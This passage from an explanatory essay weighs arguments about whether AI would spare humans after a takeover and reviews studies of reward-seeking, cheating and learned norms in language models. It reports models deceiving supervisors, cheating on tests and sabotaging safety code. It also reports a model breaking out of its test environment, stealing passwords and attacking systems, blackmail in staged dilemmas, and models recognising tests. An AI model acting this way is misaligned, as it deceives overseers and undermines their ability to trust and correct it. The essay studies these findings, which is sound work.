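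Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that captured all of the Sun's light and gave humans a millionth of it would leave them with about 2,000 times as much as the planet gets now. But one commenter pointed out that sparing humans would take the largest share of an AI's resources at the beginning, when it had little besides Earth.

Christiano considered the objection that humans ask about kindness only because they happen to be kind. A similar objection would be a problem for a prediction that AIs will love art because humans do. But any species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would be kind to its makers, so humans are a fair sample, although a sample of one.

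Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to a long list of accidents, such as people's need to trade favors before they were clever enough to keep track of them all. Christiano answers that having more separate causes makes it less likely that humans got an unusually kind combination. Other minds would have their own causes of kindness. AIs, for example, learn from human writing, and developers reward them for being helpful.

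Christiano found one opposing argument compelling. Natural selection shaped human kindness while people were still fairly unintelligent, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes smarter. Training could therefore remove the AI's kindness, though he expects this only if being kind lowers its score. He still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%.

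Soares doubts that even humans have the kind of kindness Christiano had in mind. He thinks that people who met a young alien species would rather teach it the meaning of friendship than grant its existing wishes. An AI might be just as ready to improve humans by its own standards. It is also unclear what it means to satisfy someone's preferences. An AI trying to give a baby what it wanted would have to decide whether the baby should grow up. Soares thinks there are so many ways to care about weak beings that an AI would probably not end up with one that kept humans alive.

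The treatment of farmed animals supports both men. Charities that campaign for these animals probably spend more than a millionth of the world's yearly output, which is a little over $100 million. People do show farmed animals some kindness, then, but they spend thousands of times as much on meat, well over a trillion dollars a year. The more than 25 billion chickens alive at any moment show that a species can survive in enormous numbers under a more powerful one and still live very badly. Christiano gives good reason to doubt that AIs would almost certainly have no kindness at all, but humans would need that kindness to be strong enough to outweigh whatever else the AIs wanted.

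### One history, as its survivors know it

Christiano's sample of one can still count as evidence. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that intelligent social animals do or do not tend to treat weaker beings better as they gain knowledge and wealth. Suppose also that the human record is 90% likely if there is such a tendency, and 60% likely if there isn't, since trade and resistance could have produced much of it anyway. The probability of the tendency, given the record, is then:

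(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 ÷ 0.75 = 60%

The record therefore raises the estimate from 50% to 60%. If ten countries had improved independently, and each were as strong evidence as this one record, the estimate would rise to about 98%. But countries traded with one another, conquered one another and copied one another's laws, so their histories are much weaker evidence than ten independent cases would be.

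The result also depends on what the record includes. Someone who included the growth of factory farming might think the whole record 40% likely if the tendency exists and still 60% likely if it doesn't. Their estimate of the probability that the tendency exists would then fall from 50% to 40%.

A tendency among social animals also may not extend to AI. If there is an even chance that it does, the more favorable reading of the record raises the probability of a tendency that includes AI only from 25% to 30%.

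Survival complicates the calculation further because, as with nuclear war, only survivors can study the record. Suppose that 90% of species whose restraint keeps pace with their power survive their first centuries of dangerous technology, and that 60% of other species do. If survival counts as evidence, the same formula gives 60% again. Some philosophers conclude that survivors can't learn anything from their own survival, since survivors of either kind would observe that they had survived. That would leave the estimate at 50%.

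Others disagree. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty expert marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have lived to see any other result, but he should still suspect that they missed on purpose. The dispute mostly affects evidence such as the absence of nuclear war. It matters much less for abolition or falling homicide, because a species that kept slaves and had a high murder rate could still have historians.

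Traces of other species would largely avoid the problem, since humans could find them. Jacob Cannell's observation that nobody has found the ruins of a failed intelligent species is therefore the right kind of evidence, but there is very little of it. If no earlier species on Earth built cities, none had the chance to fail in the way he describes. Even if one did, its ruins might not have lasted. Gavin Schmidt, a climate scientist, and Adam Frank, an astrophysicist, argued in 2018 that an industrial civilization from many millions of years ago would probably have left little more than unusual chemical traces in the rock.

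Some intelligent species are known to have disappeared, though not because they lost interest in reproducing. According to Aaronson, Yudkowsky has long warned that AI could do to people something like what humans did to earlier hominids. Neanderthals made tools and used fire, and they vanished about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans' spread through Europe. Researchers still debate how much of this was due to violence, competition, climate and interbreeding. The Neanderthals' encounter with modern humans is one of the few cases in which a species met close relatives that may have been somewhat more capable, and only the survivors' descendants can now study it.

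## What trained models show so far

Human history happened once, but developers can train an AI system many times and change one thing at a time. This lets them test some of what each reading predicts, though only on systems far less powerful than the ones the dispute is about.

### Whether training on a score makes a model want the score

Yudkowsky and Pope disagree about most things, but neither expects training on a score to make a system want the score itself. Ordinary tests can't show whether they're right, because a model that wants a high score acts just like one that wants to do what its developers intended, as long as the score rewards the intended behavior.

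Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, got around this by changing what models believed about the score. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, used four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in one run of reinforcement learning that included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader (the automatic process that scores answers) favored double quotation marks in computer code, while OpenAI's leadership favored single ones. In another copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. If each copy used the style it thought the grader favored, the model was seeking reward.

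The researchers did this for three style choices and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. They needed 36 copies of each version (3 styles × 6 pairings × 2 directions). On average over 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader more than earlier ones did, whichever authority opposed it. Results for pairings without the grader changed much less. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

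Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also planted beliefs about honesty. In this test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping that promise and finishing the task. The table shows the share of runs in which it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
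|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it read any documents, the late version also broke the promise about 87% of the time. In a transcript the researchers chose as an example, it reasoned: "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor. Let's implement."

These were not the versions the public used. Bronson Schoen, one of the researchers, adds that o3 was almost certainly not trained alongside other agents, whereas newer models presumably were. He thinks the cases where newer models did not act like simple reward-seekers need explaining.

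Even so, the result differs from the human case. People never came to want fitness, probably because no early human had the concept. If they had wanted it, sperm banks would have more donors than they could take. Language models have read about graders and reinforcement learning, and on some tests both early and late versions of o3 looked for the grading program in up to a third of runs. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, named for AIs whose motives center on doing well in training and evaluation, argues that reward-seeking is a natural outcome because the goal is simple and leads to high scores without unnecessary reasoning.

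This appears to count against Yudkowsky's claim, but it gives the optimists little support, because developers wanted honest help and the score was only a proxy for it. The test also can't distinguish a model that wants a high score for its own sake from one that pleases the grader to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding further training. A model with such a hidden goal would fit the left-turn reading very well.

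### How unrewarded traits spread

Models can also learn something much cruder than the pursuit of reward. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a small language model on arithmetic questions with four answer options and a hint, rewarding only correct answers. When the hints were right at least half the time in training, or at least twice as often as a random guess, the resulting models followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. Training had not rewarded deference to hints in itself, but deference had coincided with correct answers.

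The spread of this habit closely followed an equation that the geneticist George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection:

change in a trait's average = covariance between the trait and growth

For a language model, "growth" is the factor by which a training step multiplies the probability of a response. The covariance is positive if responses with the trait tend to become more likely. Suppose half of a model's responses follow the hint, and one step makes those 10% more likely and the others 10% less likely. Average growth is 1, so the covariance is 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.05, and the share of responses that follow the hint rises from 50% to 55%.

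Price's equation holds for any population whose members grow at different rates, so it is not evidence that reinforcement learning resembles natural selection in other ways. But it does make precise one part of the left-turn reading, that training strengthens whatever accompanies a high score, including things nobody meant to reward.

Whether a model learns a narrow trick or a general interest in reward may depend on how varied its training is. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a framework for measuring what pushes a model toward one or the other. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion using a simple mathematical model, in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still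 dominate if the training is varied enough.

A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose a model starts out using a trick that works on one kind of task, and uses it 100 times as often as it reasons about the grader. Each time a strategy earns a reward in a training round, it becomes 1% more common. If all 1,000 rounds use the same kind of task, both strategies grow equally and the trick keeps its lead. If the rounds are instead divided evenly among ten kinds of task, each with its own trick that starts with the same 100-to-1 lead, each trick grows for only 100 rounds and becomes about 2.7 times as common. Reasoning about the grader grows in all 1,000 rounds and becomes about 21,000 times as common, so the model ends up using it about 77 times as often as any one trick.

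Doing what the developers meant works on every kind of task, so training on varied tasks favors it too. It falls behind reward-seeking only where the grader rewards something else. If that happens in 5% of rounds, reward-seeking grows relative to it by a factor of only 1.6 over 1,000 rounds, but about 145 over 10,000. On these assumptions, a small share of faulty graders does little harm in a short training run but a great deal in a long one.

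### Whether cheating changes other behavior

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a model about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where those cheats worked. When the model learned to cheat, its behavior also got worse in situations unrelated to passing tests. In one evaluation, it tried to sabotage code for AI safety research 12% of the time. The researchers then repeated the training with a prompt that presented cheating as acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated, but the other misbehavior fell by 75% to 90%.

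*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports the same pattern. Misalignment rose only in models that learned to cheat. Prompts that described cheating as compatible with good behavior again kept the misbehavior from spreading. When invented documents taught the model the same idea beforehand, it professed the belief even under hostile questioning, but the misbehavior still spread.

People make a similar distinction. Someone who bluffs at poker doesn't usually become a liar at home, because everyone at the table has agreed to the bluffing. The experiments suggest that the effect of a reward depends partly on how the model interprets the rewarded act. This is closer to how children learn norms than to how natural selection shaped genes, and it gives developers a way to influence what a model learns by changing that interpretation, which has no equivalent in natural selection.

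A later experiment at Anthropic found a narrower effect. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 environments in which they knew it could cheat. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, stole passwords and attacked another company's systems to get an answer key, even after describing those systems as real. The model never launched such attacks before this training. But without a clear grader, the trained model seemed aligned, and the researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, it refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, but Anthropic could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible.

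If misbehavior needs a visible grader, a very powerful AI that nobody graded might behave well. Højmark and colleagues fear it would behave badly, arguing that once no grader is left, nothing ties a reward-seeker's behavior to what its developers intended. The Claude experiment supports the more hopeful view for models in small simulations. It can't show what a model would do if it could take over the grading, and the model tested was willing to tamper with its own reward.

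### What AI agents learn from one another

People learn norms in the same ways they learn skills, and their neighbors correct some of the bad norms. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) looked for something similar in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. The agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the tests of their code was faulty, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. Of the agents that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and worked alone, 7% did so anyway.

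Vaid then gave teams of agents a shared record of each member's earlier code, marked "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Agents learned both a skill and a norm from the record. A working cheat with no name attached raised cheating among lone agents from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60, presumably because it showed them how. Permission also mattered. When Vaid added one line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, although the code was the same. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34% of the agents who saw the rejected code still cheated.

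Objections from honest agents could reduce cheating. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 after one warning in the team chat, and 2 after two warnings. But once the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning. Like people, the agents followed what the group approved, whether or not it was right.

The norm was also much shorter-lived than human customs. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70% versus 32%), but the difference nearly vanished when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem. Not every model copied the cheating. With an accepted cheat in view, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5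 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Agents that work together for longer can develop good norms too. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes a study in which 936 agents did research for 12 weeks. They routinely corrected their own preliminary claims in public, and some groups commonly reported negative findings as often as positive ones. But discussion alone did not make the work rigorous. Reviewers that ran the code and data caught errors that text-only reviewers had missed, so the agents, like people, corrected mistakes most easily when they could test them.

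AI systems can also pass on traits in a way that people cannot. Bored Panda's *Scientists Taught AI To Love Owls, Then Discovered Something Disturbing* describes a study published in *Nature* in April 2026. Researchers asked a model that liked owls to write lists of numbers, then trained a second model on the lists. The second model became more likely to prefer owls too, though generally only if the two models started from the same or closely matched base models.

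A trait can change as it passes from one model to another. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that models trained on the output of a model that favored vermilion came to favor red and scarlet more strongly than vermilion. Such shifts could build up unnoticed if developers trained each new model on the last one's output.

### Whether more capable models behave better

Sumner expects agents to become more ethical as they become more intelligent, and Anthropic's successive models seem to fit this. The table combines results from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* with figures from *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the company's system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview.

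| Misbehavior in tests | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail in a staged dilemma | Claude Opus 4: up to 96% | Every model since Claude Haiku 4.5: none |
| Cheating on impossible coding problems | Claude Opus 4.6: 45.0% | Claude Mythos Preview: 37.5% |
| The same, after an instruction not to cheat | Claude Opus 4.6: 37.5% | Claude Mythos Preview: 20.0% |
| Cheating on impossible computer tasks | Claude Opus 4.6: 24.0% | Claude Mythos Preview: 13.3% |
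| The same, after an instruction not to cheat | Claude Opus 4.6: 31.6% | Claude Mythos Preview: 3.8% |

However, Anthropic revised its safety training after Claude 4, so the improvement may not have come from greater intelligence. The company warns that training directly on a test can suppress bad behavior on that test without improving behavior elsewhere.

The trend is less consistent over a longer period. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports tests in which a model could cheat only by causing serious harm and evading oversight. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cheated on fewer than 10% of these tasks, the later Claude Sonnet 4 on more than half, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on fewer than 10% again. According to CyberScoop, the UK's AI Security Institute found no link between capability and cheating, and its researchers suspect that cheating depends on training methods instead.

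Comparisons between companies depend heavily on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 copied no cheats in Vaid's experiments, and every OpenAI model in them did worse. But Vaid cites a 2026 study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did. A low copying rate isn't always a sign of good conduct, since the cheat may be hard for the model to carry out. A newer model can also be worse than older ones. According to Højmark and colleagues, METR detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

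Understanding a rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it, and a more capable model may simply write better excuses for breaking it. In the UK institute's tests, models that had broken rules said this was wrong less than half the time when a user challenged them. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes a finding that 72% of cheating episodes included a written rationale, often presenting the cheat as legitimate problem-solving.

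Tests can also miss ordinary misbehavior. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that Anthropic's system cards made Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 sound very well aligned, but that the models often didn't seem that way in daily use. The essay also reports that AIs barely try on tasks that are very hard to check, such as conceptual writing. If so, conduct may be improving fastest where developers can measure it.

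A larger gap in the evidence is how models would behave if nobody could stop them. Claude Opus 5.5 didn't cheat in any of 84 trials, which is consistent with a true cheating rate of up to about 3.5%. More trials could narrow that range, but no number of coding problems reproduces a situation in which the model has that much power. Researchers can stage one, but the model may not believe it. Højmark and colleagues show GPT-5.5 recognizing a conflict between grader and user as a test, and then siding with the user. Soares's and Sumner's readings also both allow for good behavior at this stage. The company in Soares's invented example saw only good behavior until its systems' abilities spread, so falling rates of cheating do little to decide between the two readings.

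### Whether models can learn from the moral record

Language models pick up the values of a period surprisingly easily. Astral Codex Ten describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to give birds their nineteenth-century names. The model also began to produce nineteenth-century opinions, such as that a woman's proper place is in the home.

In an earlier project, *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to use this kind of link to teach models how morals change. They worried that AI trained on present opinions would reinforce present moral mistakes. They collected 38 gigabytes of books, laws, newspapers and other writing from 1221 to 2022. For each of nine centuries, they trained two versions of Meta's Llama 3, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion, on that century's text. The 18 models stood in for people of the thirteenth to twenty-first centuries.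 The researchers compared the models' values by asking them thousands of questions and summarizing the answers along 19 dimensions, such as how a model chooses between two conflicting moral rules.

ProgressGym sets three tasks. In the first, an AI system must keep up with values as they change from century to century. In the second, it must predict the values of later centuries. In the third and most ambitious, the AI influences the simulated people while it learns from them, and the task measures whether their values fall behind the real course of history.

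Qiu and colleagues tried retraining an AI on each century's preferences, and also tried extending recent trends into the future. Under one common training method, an AI that made no forecast scored best at anticipating later values (31.7, against 31.3 for the best forecaster). Under another, a forecaster that allowed for changes in the pace of change did best. The researchers call these results exploratory and acknowledge that their models reflect historical values only to a limited extent.

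Two problems are more fundamental. Llama 3 had already been trained on a great deal of modern text, so even the "thirteenth-century" model had learned about abolition and votes for women. The anticipation task also measures progress by closeness to the values of later centuries. The researchers chose this measure to avoid taking sides on which values are right, but it rewards an AI for predicting any change, whether that is the end of slavery or growing indifference to farmed animals.

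Later work addresses the contamination problem. In December 2025, the economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth and colleagues described models trained from scratch on old text, including one trained on nothing written after 1913. Such a model's training data contains no record of later moral changes, so its forecasts would be a fairer test.

Tianyi Qiu and other researchers later proposed in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back and so entrench them. In simulations, this loop could lead a whole group to settle on a false belief. In records of ChatGPT use, the variety of ideas in conversations dropped after new versions of the underlying model came out, and stayed lower. That fits the hypothesis, though a change in who used the chatbot, or for what, could have had the same effect.
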